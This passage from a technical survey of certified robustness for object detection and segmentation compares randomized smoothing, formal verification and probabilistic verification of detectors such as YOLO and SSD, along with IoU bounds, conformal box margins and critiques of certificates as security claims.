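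Jia and colleagues tested this on 500 images from VOC 2007, with σ = 0.5, ε = 0.5, k′ = 1 and k = 3. The joint bounds raised certified recall from 48.8% to 66.4% and certified precision from 23.6% to 31.3%. Since each output has three labels, a precision of 31.3% means an average of 0.94 guaranteed true labels per image.

Because the output size is fixed, e also gives a bound on IoU. If there are d true labels, the union has k + d − (intersection) members, so

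IoU ≥ e / (k + d − e)

If the output size could vary, e alone would not be enough to guarantee an IoU, because an attacker could add any number of false labels. With three returned labels and two true ones, e = 1 guarantees an IoU of 0.25 and e = 2 guarantees 0.67. If an image has only one true label, the IoU cannot exceed 1/3, because two of the three returned labels must be wrong.

Jia and colleagues also report a certified F1 score, 2e/(k + d), which is the Dice coefficient of the two sets. An F1 score of F corresponds to an IoU of F/(2 − F). This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality their average certified F1 of 42.6% implies an average guaranteed IoU of at least 0.27.

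The theorem holds for any reference set. If the reference is the smoothed model's own set of k labels on the clean image, chosen from separate noisy copies, the guaranteed IoU is e/(2k − e). With k = 3 and e = 2, at least two of the three labels are kept, so the IoU is at least 0.5.

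## Guarantees for the original, unsmoothed network

The guarantees above cover a smoothed model. Someone who has already tested and approved a detector may want a guarantee for that detector, run once per image as usual. Formal verification can prove that no perturbation in a chosen set moves the box too far, but it currently works only for fairly small networks. Probabilistic verification works on full-size detectors, but it shows only that random perturbations rarely do harm.

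### Enclosing every reachable box

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues verify a box with a two-stage method that they later published as VerifIoU. They first compute a range for each edge that holds for every perturbation in the set. They then find the lowest IoU within those ranges by checking the 16 corner combinations, as in median smoothing.

The simplest tool for the first stage is interval bound propagation. Each pixel starts as a range of values, and the program computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. This method ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, suppose two neurons both equal x, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the computed range is −1 to 1. A tighter method called CROWN bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input, so the two terms cancel.

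Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested two small networks on 40 images each. One has two convolutional layers and finds a handwritten digit on a 90 × 90 black background. The other has three and finds the runway in 256 × 256 colour images from LARD, a dataset of aerial views of runways. Both networks output only four coordinates, so there are no scores, labels or duplicate boxes to handle.

They considered three perturbations: a uniform change in brightness, a uniform change in contrast, and white noise, which changes every pixel value independently by up to a set amount. The table gives the certified box accuracy (the share of boxes with a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.5) using CROWN and the exact minimum IoU.

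| Perturbation | Digits | Runways |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 100% at 0.0002, 66.6% at 0.0004, 7.7% at 0.0006 | 97.2% at 0.0004, 75.0% at 0.0006, 27.8% at 0.0008 |
| Brightness | 100% at 0.0004, 92.3% at 0.001 | 94.4% at 0.004, 86.1% at 0.006, 66.7% at 0.008 |
| Contrast | 88.6% at 0.001, 8.6% at 0.0014 | 82.5% at 0.01, 58.8% at 0.02, 38.1% at 0.03 |

The first stage matters at least as much as the IoU calculation. Interval bound propagation certified no boxes. For runways with white noise of 0.0004, a mixture of the two methods that needs less compute certified only 8.3%.

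The white-noise limits are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image. On a 256 × 256 colour image, every perturbation within this limit has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.36, the input radius in the COCO experiment with median smoothing. A smoothing certificate with that radius would therefore cover all of these perturbations, along with many larger changes to a few pixels, but only for the smoothed model.

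The runway network was also less stable when the aircraft was far away. Early in one landing approach, a brightness change of 0.002 lowered the guaranteed IoU to 0.34.

### Formal verification of SSD and YOLO models

Brückner and colleagues verified more realistic detectors, which produce many candidate boxes with scores. They trained an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and two small YOLOv3 models with 8.7 million each to find runways in LARD images of at most 128 × 128 pixels.

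Each image contains one runway, so the detector returns the candidate with the highest score. When the image is perturbed, any of several candidates might score highest. The program keeps every candidate whose highest possible score exceeds the best score that any candidate is guaranteed to reach. It certifies the image if all of these have the right label, a high enough score and enough overlap with the true runway. If the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each separately.

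The table shows how many of 50 correctly detected runways they certified. The YOLOv3 rows are for the 128 × 128 model.

| Model and perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, brightness | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| SSD, contrast | 42 | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, brightness | 50 | 42 | 40 | 12 |
| YOLOv3, contrast | 50 | 43 | 40 | 0 |
| YOLOv3, horizontal motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

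Only 3 of these 1,000 cases timed out. The rest ended in either a proof that the detector was robust or a demonstration that it wasn't, and smoothing can't show that a detector isn't robust.

These perturbations are hundreds of times larger than the white noise in the earlier test, but each is set by one number, such as the change in brightness, while white noise on a 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 independent values. The certificates therefore don't protect against an attacker who can change pixels independently.

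Brückner and colleagues also had to make their networks easier to verify, so they replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small area, with average pooling, which is easier to bound. On 64 × 64 images, this barely changed the mAP@50 (86.6 instead of 86.9). For a brightness change of 0.3, they certified all 50 images with average pooling, in a mean of under a minute per image, but only 15 with max pooling, where 33 timed out after half an hour. Their tighter IoU ranges, by contrast, hardly affected the total time because they took longer to compute.

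The annual competition for verification tools uses an even smaller detector, a version of YOLOv2 with a greatly reduced backbone (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The network takes 52 × 52 colour images and outputs 845 candidate boxes, five for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid. A tool has to prove that at least one candidate still predicts the right object with enough confidence. The proof covers only the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, and does not have to bound the IoU.

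A standard YOLO input of 640 × 640 pixels has about 150 times as many values. According to *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026), even basic bound propagation at that size could need more than 5,000 GB of memory.

### A probabilistic guarantee for the full YOLO pipeline

Liu and colleagues therefore replace the first stage with sampling. They want to show that a detector, including its non-maximum suppression, still finds a given object under most random perturbations. It counts as found if at least one output box has the right label and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. Their method has four steps:

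1. Run the network on 30,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image. For each number in the raw output, record the largest deviation from its clean value.
2. Run it on 5,000 new copies. Find the smallest factor c such that c times the recorded deviations covers every new output. This gives a range for each number, and together the ranges form a region of possible outputs.
3. Check non-maximum suppression over the whole region. Look for a candidate box that always has the right label, a score of at least 0.25 and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. In addition, no box with an IoU below τ may be able to suppress it.
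4. If there is no such candidate, take an output in the region that violates the requirement. Use 2,000 more copies to estimate how far it lies from anything the network really produces. If it is far away, cut a ball around it out of the region and repeat step 3.

Step 2 fits only one number, c, so the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the output, which matters for a detector with 25,200 candidate boxes.

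Step 3 works because boxes suppress only other boxes with the same label. If the safe candidate is suppressed, the box that replaces it therefore also has the right label, and its IoU with the true box is at least τ. This check uses an optimization solver rather than sampling and takes about 5 seconds per object.

Step 4 helps because the region contains combinations of values that never occur together. Liu and colleagues allow one such refinement. The sampled region and the refinement may each miss up to 0.99% of perturbations, and each has about a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. With 37,000 samples per object, the guarantee therefore holds for at least 98% of perturbations, with 98% confidence.

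The method was tested on eight YOLO models, using 100 COCO images with 527 objects. Each perturbation changed every pixel value by an amount drawn uniformly from within ±1/255 or ±2/255. The results were then checked against a million further random perturbations per object. The method had verified 85% to 97% of the objects that survived all million. Of the objects it verified, at least 98.6% survived them all.

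The steps can be adapted to other failures, such as false boxes, by changing only the check in step 3.

### The gap between the bounds and attacks

Liu and colleagues also compared their IoU bounds with the IoU under projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes the image step by step to lower the IoU. The average absolute gap between the two was 0.42 to 0.53 for τ = 0.5 and 0.39 to 0.46 for τ = 0.7. For a baseline that used a million random samples, the gap was 0.47 to 0.62 for τ = 0.5 and 0.47 to 0.57 for τ = 0.7. Liu and colleagues take the smaller gaps as evidence that their bounds are tighter.

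The gap shows how much the bound might still improve only if the certificate covers every perturbation, so that no attack can push the IoU below the bound. A guarantee for 98% of random perturbations doesn't rule out such an attack, so an absolute gap of 0.5 could mean either that the bound is far too low or that an attack can do far more damage than the bound suggests. Comparing the bound with the IoU that 98% of random perturbations reach would be a better test.

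Random noise is a poor substitute for an attack on a large image. If each of the 1,228,800 values in a 640 × 640 image can change by at most 1/255, an attack can move the image an ℓ2 distance of 4.3. Random noise within the same limit typically moves the image only 0.002 in the direction of that attack, about 1,900 times less. Even among millions of noise samples, the largest movement in that direction would be far below 4.3.

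Brückner and colleagues call the method's certificates unsound for this reason, "even for small models". However, Liu and colleagues also describe a version for small networks that uses formal bounds instead of sampling. They say they aim at realistic disturbances such as sensor noise, not attacks. A 98% guarantee may or may not be enough for that purpose. If the noise in each frame of a video were independent, the guarantee would allow a detector to lose an object in 18 of the 900 frames in half a minute.

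### The same guarantee from fewer samples

A much simpler test gives the same 98% guarantee. It runs the complete detector on 194 randomly perturbed images and checks whether the detector finds the object each time. If the detector's true success rate were below 98%, the chance of 194 successes in a row would be less than 0.98¹⁹⁴, or just under 2%. So 194 successes establish a rate of at least 98% with 98% confidence. With 37,000 successes, the same calculation raises the guaranteed rate to about 99.99%.

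Liu and colleagues instead estimate that direct sampling would take more than 11 million runs. Their formula treats the IoU of each of the 25,200 candidate boxes as a separate unknown, but whether the detector found one object is a yes-or-no question. Their output region is still somewhat useful because it includes outputs that the sample didn't contain, which adds a margin of caution. The stated guarantee does not reflect that margin.

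### The comparison with median smoothing

Liu and colleagues compared their method with median smoothing on 50 COCO images, using YOLO11x and Gaussian noise with σ = ε/3. Each cell gives the average gap to the PGD attack for τ = 0.5, then for τ = 0.7:

| Method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.47 |
| Median smoothing | 0.44 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.53 |

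The differences are small, and the gap again has no clear meaning. Median smoothing covers perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to ε. For ε = 1/255, that is enough to change one colour value in the image by one step. The attack's step sizes suggest that it could change every value by that much, which would put it far outside the certified radius. To test the certificate, the attack would also need to target the smoothed model.

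They also estimate that smoothing would need 3.9 billion samples to certify a radius of 2/255. This number follows from their choice of noise, σ = 1/765, which makes the radius six times the noise level. At ε = 6σ, an event must have a probability above Φ(6) to keep its majority, so it can fail on at most one noisy copy in a billion. Even if every sampled copy succeeds, showing this with 98% confidence takes

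ln(50) / (1 − Φ(6)) ≈ 4 billion samples

But the user of a smoothed model chooses σ and has no reason to choose such a small value. At ε = 3σ, the ratio in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the formula gives about 2,900 samples. At ε = 1.44σ, the ratio in Chiang and colleagues' COCO experiment, 51 samples are enough for one bound at this confidence. The noise would then be about 1.4 steps of the pixel scale, which would hardly affect a detector.

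Smoothing has a serious problem with perturbations that are bounded per value, and more samples won't solve it. Covering every change of up to 2/255 per value in a 640 × 640 image requires an ℓ2 radius of 8.7. At ε = 1.44σ, that means a noise level σ of about 6 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which would make the image unrecognizable.

### Probabilistic analysis of segmentation networks

The idea of fitting a single number also works for masks. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues enclose the label scores of all pixels in one region. They run the network on up to 4,000 randomly perturbed copies of an image, compress the outputs, and take their convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains them all. They then run the network on 8,000 new copies and find the point in the hull nearest to each output.

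Hashemi and colleagues use the remaining errors to set a margin around the hull. They scale the errors, keep only the largest one for each copy across all pixels and labels, and set the margin from the second-largest of these 8,000 numbers. A pixel is certified if the lowest possible score of its label is above the highest possible score of every other label. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave all the certified pixels unchanged. Unlike SegCertify, this method doesn't need stricter tests for larger images, because each copy contributes only one number.

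At this level, the method took 6 to 18 minutes per image for networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. For HRNetV2 on Cityscapes, with 66 million parameters, Hashemi and colleagues used a simpler version without the hull. This version needed 921 copies for the margin, took 3.5 minutes per image, and covers 99% of perturbations.

They compared this version with published results for SegCertify and for the adaptive method of Anani and colleagues:

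| ℓ2 radius | Uncertified, SegCertify | Uncertified, adaptive method | Uncertified, Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.071% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

Hashemi and colleagues point out that the guarantees differ, and the last column shows how much. The share of uncertified pixels hardly changes even when the radius grows fivefold. A random perturbation of length 0.82, spread over the 6.3 million values of a Cityscapes image, changes each value by less than a tenth of an intensity step, and almost any network would be stable under such a small change. SegCertify adds noise with σ = 0.25 or more to every value, which lets it cover the worst perturbation of the same length.

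The IoU bound from pixel certificates, C/(G + U), also holds here for at least 99% of random perturbations. At the network's output size of 256 × 512, 0.076% is about 100 pixels. If all 100 lay along the outline of one 30 × 30 object, half inside and half outside, the guaranteed IoU would be 850/950, or 0.89.

### Which model and which perturbations

Let f be the original network and g the smoothed model. The three kinds of guarantee are:

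- **Formal verification:** for every δ in a chosen set, f(x + δ) meets the requirement.
- **Probabilistic verification:** for at least a stated share of the δ drawn from a chosen distribution, f(x + δ) meets the requirement.
- **Randomized smoothing:** for every δ of length at most ε, g(x + δ) meets the requirement.

The table compares the main experiments. For smoothing, the confidence levels are those stated by the original papers.

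| Work | Model covered | Perturbations covered | Confidence | Cost per certificate | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brückner and colleagues | Original | Every brightness, contrast or blur change in a range | Proof without sampling | Seconds to 15 minutes on average | 11.3 million parameters, 128 × 128, one object |
| Liu and colleagues | Original, with suppression | At least 98% of random draws | 98% | 37,000 runs | Full-size YOLO models, many objects |
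| Hashemi and colleagues | Original | At least 99% or 99.9% of random draws | 99.7% | 3.5 to 18 minutes | 66 million parameters, 1,024 × 2,048 |
| Chiang and colleagues | Smoothed | Every change of ℓ2 length up to 0.36 | 99.999% per bound | 2,000 runs | YOLOv3 on COCO, many objects |
| Kumar and Goldstein | Smoothed | Every change of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 | 99% | 20,000 runs | MTCNN, one face |

With Gaussian noise, probabilistic verification and smoothing both start by measuring how f behaves on noisy copies of x. Suppose sampling shows that f finds an object on 98% of these copies. By the probability-shift bound, f then finds it on at least 85% of the noisy copies of any image within distance σ of x. This guarantee is for the original network, but it holds only when noise is added to the input.

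## What a certified IoU says about a detection

Most smoothing certificates for boxes guarantee that, under any perturbation within the input radius, the smoothed model's box stays close to the one it returns for the clean image. They don't guarantee that the box surrounds a real object or that an attacker would stay within the radius.

### Stability and correctness

If we know the true box, we can use the triangle inequality to turn a stability guarantee into a lower bound on the IoU with the true box. Suppose the smoothed model's clean box has an IoU of 0.85 with the true box, and the certified distance D is 0.2. The clean box is at distance 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 from the true box, so the box returned under attack is at most 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 away, and its IoU with the true box is at least 0.65. On labeled images, median smoothing can skip this step and compute the worst-case IoU with the true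 box directly.

A good certificate doesn't make a wrong box more accurate. If the clean box has an IoU of only 0.2 with the object and D is 0.1, the box under attack is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 away from the truth, so its IoU can't exceed 0.3. The certificate therefore proves that no perturbation within the radius can correct the mistake. Similarly, a missed object with D = 0 stays missed under any perturbation within the radius.

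In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favors the same label with probability 0.75. It gets a certificate for every image, although most of its answers may be wrong.

A deployed detector has no true box for a new image, so it can't calculate the 0.65. Developers can measure how often the clean distance plus D stays below 0.5 on a labeled test set. They can expect a similar share on new images of the same kind, but they won't know which of the new boxes are correct.

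### From a worst-case IoU to a hit or a miss

The usual IoU threshold of 0.5 for a correct box comes from the Pascal VOC challenge. Its organizers chose a low value because human annotators don't draw boxes precisely. The right box for a person with outstretched arms, for instance, is partly a matter of judgment. COCO's main score averages results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which rewards detectors with more accurate boxes.

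A box with the right label is a guaranteed hit at every threshold up to its worst-case IoU. A worst-case IoU of 0.65 passes the first four of COCO's ten thresholds. If D is 0.2, even a perfect clean box is guaranteed to pass only seven. To guarantee a hit at 0.95, center smoothing needs a D of at most 0.05. Because of its factor of three, at least 69% of the noisy boxes must lie within a Jaccard distance of 1/60 from the returned box at ε = 0.5σ, and the required share rises with ε.

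Chiang and colleagues report certified AP only at a threshold of 0.5, although a reviewer suggested adding 0.3 and 0.7. Fewer boxes pass a stricter threshold, so their certified AP averaged over COCO's ten thresholds can't exceed the 4.18% they reached at 0.5 and is probably much lower.

### Small and large boxes

The same error in pixels reduces overlap much more for a small box than for a large one. The table shows this for square boxes that start as an exact fit around an object and shrink toward its center.

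| Object size in pixels | IoU after losing 10 pixels on each side | Loss on each side that leaves an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 400 | 0.90 | 58.6 pixels |
| 100 × 100 | 0.64 | 14.6 pixels |
| 40 × 40 | 0.25 | 5.9 pixels |
| 32 × 32 | 0.14 | 4.7 pixels |

About 41% of the objects in COCO are small, meaning that their area is below 32 × 32 pixels. At the 0.95 IoU threshold, a 32 × 32 box can shrink by only 0.4 pixels on each side, which is probably less than the error in the human annotation.

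A relative measure like IoU makes sense for a robot or a car. A vehicle twice as far away looks half as wide, so a box that cuts off a tenth of its width misses 18 centimetres of a 1.8-metre car at either distance. But if noise shifts the edges by about the same number of pixels on every object, distant objects will lose their certificates first.

### Boxes that cut off part of the object

Boxes with the same IoU can differ in how much of the object they cover. Here are three boxes for an object of 100 × 100 pixels:

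| Box | IoU | Share of the object covered |
|---|---|---|
| 80 × 80, centered inside the object | 0.64 | 64% |
| 100 × 100, shifted sideways by 22 pixels | 0.64 | 78% |
| 125 × 125, centered around the object | 0.64 | 100% |

A car could hit an object whose predicted box is too small, because its planning software may treat everything outside the box as empty space. A box that is too large wastes space but leaves no part of the object outside it.

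A certified IoU of 0.65 with the true box guarantees that the returned box covers at least 65% of the true box. The fraction covered is the area of the intersection divided by the area of the true box. It is never below the IoU, because the union is at least as large as the true box.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) shows how rarely ordinary detectors cover an object completely. It studies a landing system that finds the runway in a camera image, crops the image to the detected box, and then locates the runway's corners to work out the aircraft's position. This last step becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners, so the crop must not cut off the corners.

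On test images of runways, the detector YOLOv5 had an mAP of 96.88%. The score fell to 0.77% when each box also had to contain the entire runway. This requirement is very strict, since a box fails if it is a fraction of a pixel too small. Averaged over required coverages from 80% to 100%, the score was 46.92%.

### How far to enlarge a box

A safety margin can make up for a box that is too small. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, calculate how large the margin must be. If the IoU of a box with the true object is at least α, then multiplying the box's width and height by

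k = (2 − α)/α

while keeping its center fixed always covers the object. At an IoU of 0.5, k is 3.

The worst case is a box with the right height that starts at one end of the object and covers only a share α of the object's width. If the object has width w, the box has half-width αw/2 and stops (1 − α)w short of the far end. For the box to reach that end, its half-width must grow to αw/2 + (1 − α)w, which is (2 − α)/α times the original.

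Schuster and colleagues show that no other case is worse by considering the overlap between the box and the object. If the IoU is at least α, the overlap contains at least α times the object's area, so its width and height are each at least α times the object's. Multiplying the overlap's width and height by k around its center therefore covers the object, wherever in the object the overlap lies. The box contains the overlap and still does when both grow by k around their own centers, so the enlarged box also covers the object.

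Schuster and colleagues compared this factor with the factors actually needed for car widths. They ran a small YOLOv5 model on the driving-simulator images it had been trained on.

| IoU at least | Factor that always suffices | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

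A certified IoU should be paired with the factor that always suffices, because an attacker looks for the worst case. For the guaranteed IoU of 0.65, this factor is about 2.1. The average factors are smaller, but they describe ordinary errors on familiar images.

Factors this large cause problems in traffic. At k = 3, a correct box around a car 2 metres wide becomes 6 metres wide. If the car drives in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, its box extends 1.25 metres into each neighbouring lane. A planner that already keeps some distance needs less enlargement, but the reduction can be small. For the largest car that German law allows, seen diagonally, a 50-centimetre buffer on each side only lowers the required factor from 3 to 2.87.

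The edge bounds from median smoothing allow a much smaller margin than the IoU alone. In the earlier example of a 100 × 100 target whose edges could move up to 10 pixels inward or 5 outward, the worst-case IoU was 0.64, which requires scaling the box by a factor of 2.1. With the edge bounds, adding 10 pixels to each side is enough to cover the target, which scales the smallest possible box by a factor of 1.25.

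### Margins calibrated on labeled images

Conformal prediction sets margins from data instead of the worst case. For one object per image, the method used by Zouzou and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the detector on labeled images that it did not see in training.
2. For each edge, record how far the predicted edge would have to move outward to reach the true one.
3. To allow a failure rate of α, choose a margin for each edge that is large enough on a share of about 1 − α/4 of these images.
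4. Add the four margins to the box on every new image.

Each margin is too small on at most α/4 of new images on average, so by the union bound the enlarged box contains the whole object with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any detector, provided the new images come from the same distribution as the labeled ones.

Zouzou and colleagues used α = 0.3, so they aimed to cover 70% of the runways completely. They covered 74% to 77%, with average margins of 7 to 12 pixels per side. YOLOv5's score on the metric that requires full coverage rose from 0.77% to 56.86%, while its ordinary mAP fell from 96.88% to 92.67%. A landing system would surely need a smaller α, and therefore larger boxes.

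*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to images with many objects. It calibrates the confidence threshold first, then the margin and the set of possible labels for each box. The experiments use the detector DETR, with 2,500 COCO images for calibration and another 2,500 for testing.

Covering objects completely requires enlarging their boxes much more than covering nearly all of their area. When an average of 5% of the objects in an image were allowed to extend beyond their boxes, the boxes grew to about 1.58 times their original size. When an average of 5% of each object's area was allowed to lie outside, they grew to only 1.06 times their original size.

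The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of false boxes. To have enough boxes for all the objects, the method kept an average of 19 to 26 per image, although a COCO image contains only about seven labeled objects.

These guarantees cover ordinary errors, not attacks. An attacker chooses the perturbation to make the detector fail, so the attacked image no longer comes from the calibration distribution. Even without an attack, the guarantee holds only on average over images and calibration sets, so the margins may regularly fail for one type of object.

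Smoothing and conformal margins could be combined, although neither paper tests this. A program would calibrate the margins on the boxes that the smoothed model predicts for clean images. On a new image, which may be under attack, it would take the outer percentile for each edge instead of the median, then add the margins. The clean image lies within ε of the attacked one, so the percentile lemma guarantees that the outer percentiles form a box containing the smoothed model's box for the clean image. With the margins added, the box would therefore cover the true object on at least a share 1 − α of images, whatever the perturbation within the radius, apart from sampling error. This guarantee would be about the true object, though still an average over images.

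### The size of a certified perturbation

The radius in the COCO experiment with median smoothing, ε = 0.36, is very small per pixel. A YOLOv3 test command for COCO on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, sets the input size to 608 pixels. An image of 608 × 608 pixels has 1,108,992 colour values. If a perturbation changes them all equally, each can change by at most

0.36 / √1,108,992 ≈ 0.00034

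on a scale from 0 to 1. This is 0.087 of a step in an 8-bit image, so an ordinary image file couldn't even store such a change. An attacker who edits the file can instead change 8,427 of the values by one full step each, about 0.8% of the total. Another option is to change an area of about 5 × 5 pixels by ten steps.

Two photographs of the same motionless scene usually differ by more than the certified radius. Sensor noise that changes each pixel value by one step has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.1, more than eleven times the radius. Such noise is unlikely to change the smoothed model's output, because it is far weaker than the noise the model averages over, but the certificate doesn't cover it.

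ℓ2 certificates remain weak against attacks that limit the change to each value. By Cullen and colleagues' conversion between norms, the certificate here covers all such attacks only up to the same 0.087 steps per value. Many attack studies allow 8 steps, about 92 times as much.

### Threats outside the ℓ2 ball

Most attacks on the physical scene change the image far more than the certified radius allows. Changing one pixel from black to white produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, almost five times the radius. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each of their values by half the intensity range produces a norm of 43. Chiang and colleagues mention printed patches and clothing that hide people from detectors, and neither would fit within their certified radius.

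Even slight changes in lighting fall outside the certified radius. Brightening every value by one step has a norm of 4.1, though nobody would notice the change. Rotating the camera moves almost every edge in the image and can change many pixels completely.

Such changes need their own certificates. In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) developed smoothing for particular image transformations and achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. *COMMIT* takes a similar approach for boxes, and other methods cover brightness or patches. A detector certified against one of these changes may still be vulnerable to the others.

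An ℓ2 certificate is most relevant when an attacker can alter the digital image itself, for example an uploaded file. In 2020, Chiang and colleagues knew of no adversarial attacks outside research. They noted that some people may want to use such attacks to protect their privacy, which certified detectors could make harder.

### Certificates as security claims

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and that calling it a guarantee may do harm because users who believe a model is safe may neglect other protections. Cullen and colleagues call this "security theater".

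An adversarial example can also receive a certificate, so a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with an image. To change a certified label, however, an attack needs a perturbation larger than the certified radius. Similarly, a box certificate computed on an attacked image still limits the distance to the original image's box, provided that the attacker stayed within the radius. If the attacker went further, the original image's box could be anywhere. The system's security therefore depends on the defender's assumption about the size of the perturbation, which an attacker can exceed.

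Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, who learn where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This makes sense, although knowing the radius only makes existing weak points faster to find.

They consider two objections to their argument. The first is that a partial improvement is still an improvement. They accept this, but think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh it. The second is that certificates are currently for specialists, who know the certificates' limits. They reply that industries relying on these models also have non-specialist decision-makers, who may overestimate what a certificate covers.

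Neither reply gives a reason to stop using certificates. Cullen and colleagues offer no evidence that users of certified models have neglected other protections, and the problem they describe is mostly one of communication. A clear statement about a smoothed detector would include the norm and radius, the noise level, the confidence, the reference box and the chance of abstention, all of which the phrase "certified robust" leaves out.

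They also suggest that a missing certificate may be the most useful signal. In a detector, a large D could trigger a check by another sensor or a person. This would also cause many false alarms, because small or partly hidden objects often have weak certificates even when there is no attack.

### Why average radii mislead

Researchers often summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless model can score well on this metric.

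They compare two classifiers on a dataset with two equally common labels, with σ = 1. One always gives the same label, so it is right on half of the images and completely stable. The other gives the correct label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. The smoothed version of the second is right on every image, but the averages don't reflect this:

| Noisy copies per image | Always the same label | Correct on 90% of copies |
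|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier always has the higher average. Its radius can grow without limit, while the other classifier's radius cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or about 1.28.

The cause is the shape of Φ⁻¹, which rises steeply near 1. Raising the share of correct noisy copies from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 76%. A few easy images can therefore dominate the average. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with higher average radii did worse on hard images than simple training with noise. They achieved the best average radius yet on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and focusing on easy ones. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of the share of correct noisy copies instead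 of the average radius.

An average of D would have a similar flaw. Suppose one smoothed detector finds a face in every image with D = 0.2. Another finds a face in only half of the images, also with D = 0.2, and returns a certified "no box" with D = 0 for the rest. The second detector has the better average, 0.1 instead of 0.2, because it misses half the faces.

Using the worst-case IoU with the true box, and counting each missed object as 0, would remove this advantage. The distribution of these values would show how many objects pass each threshold, and separate distributions by object size would show whether small objects have any guarantee.
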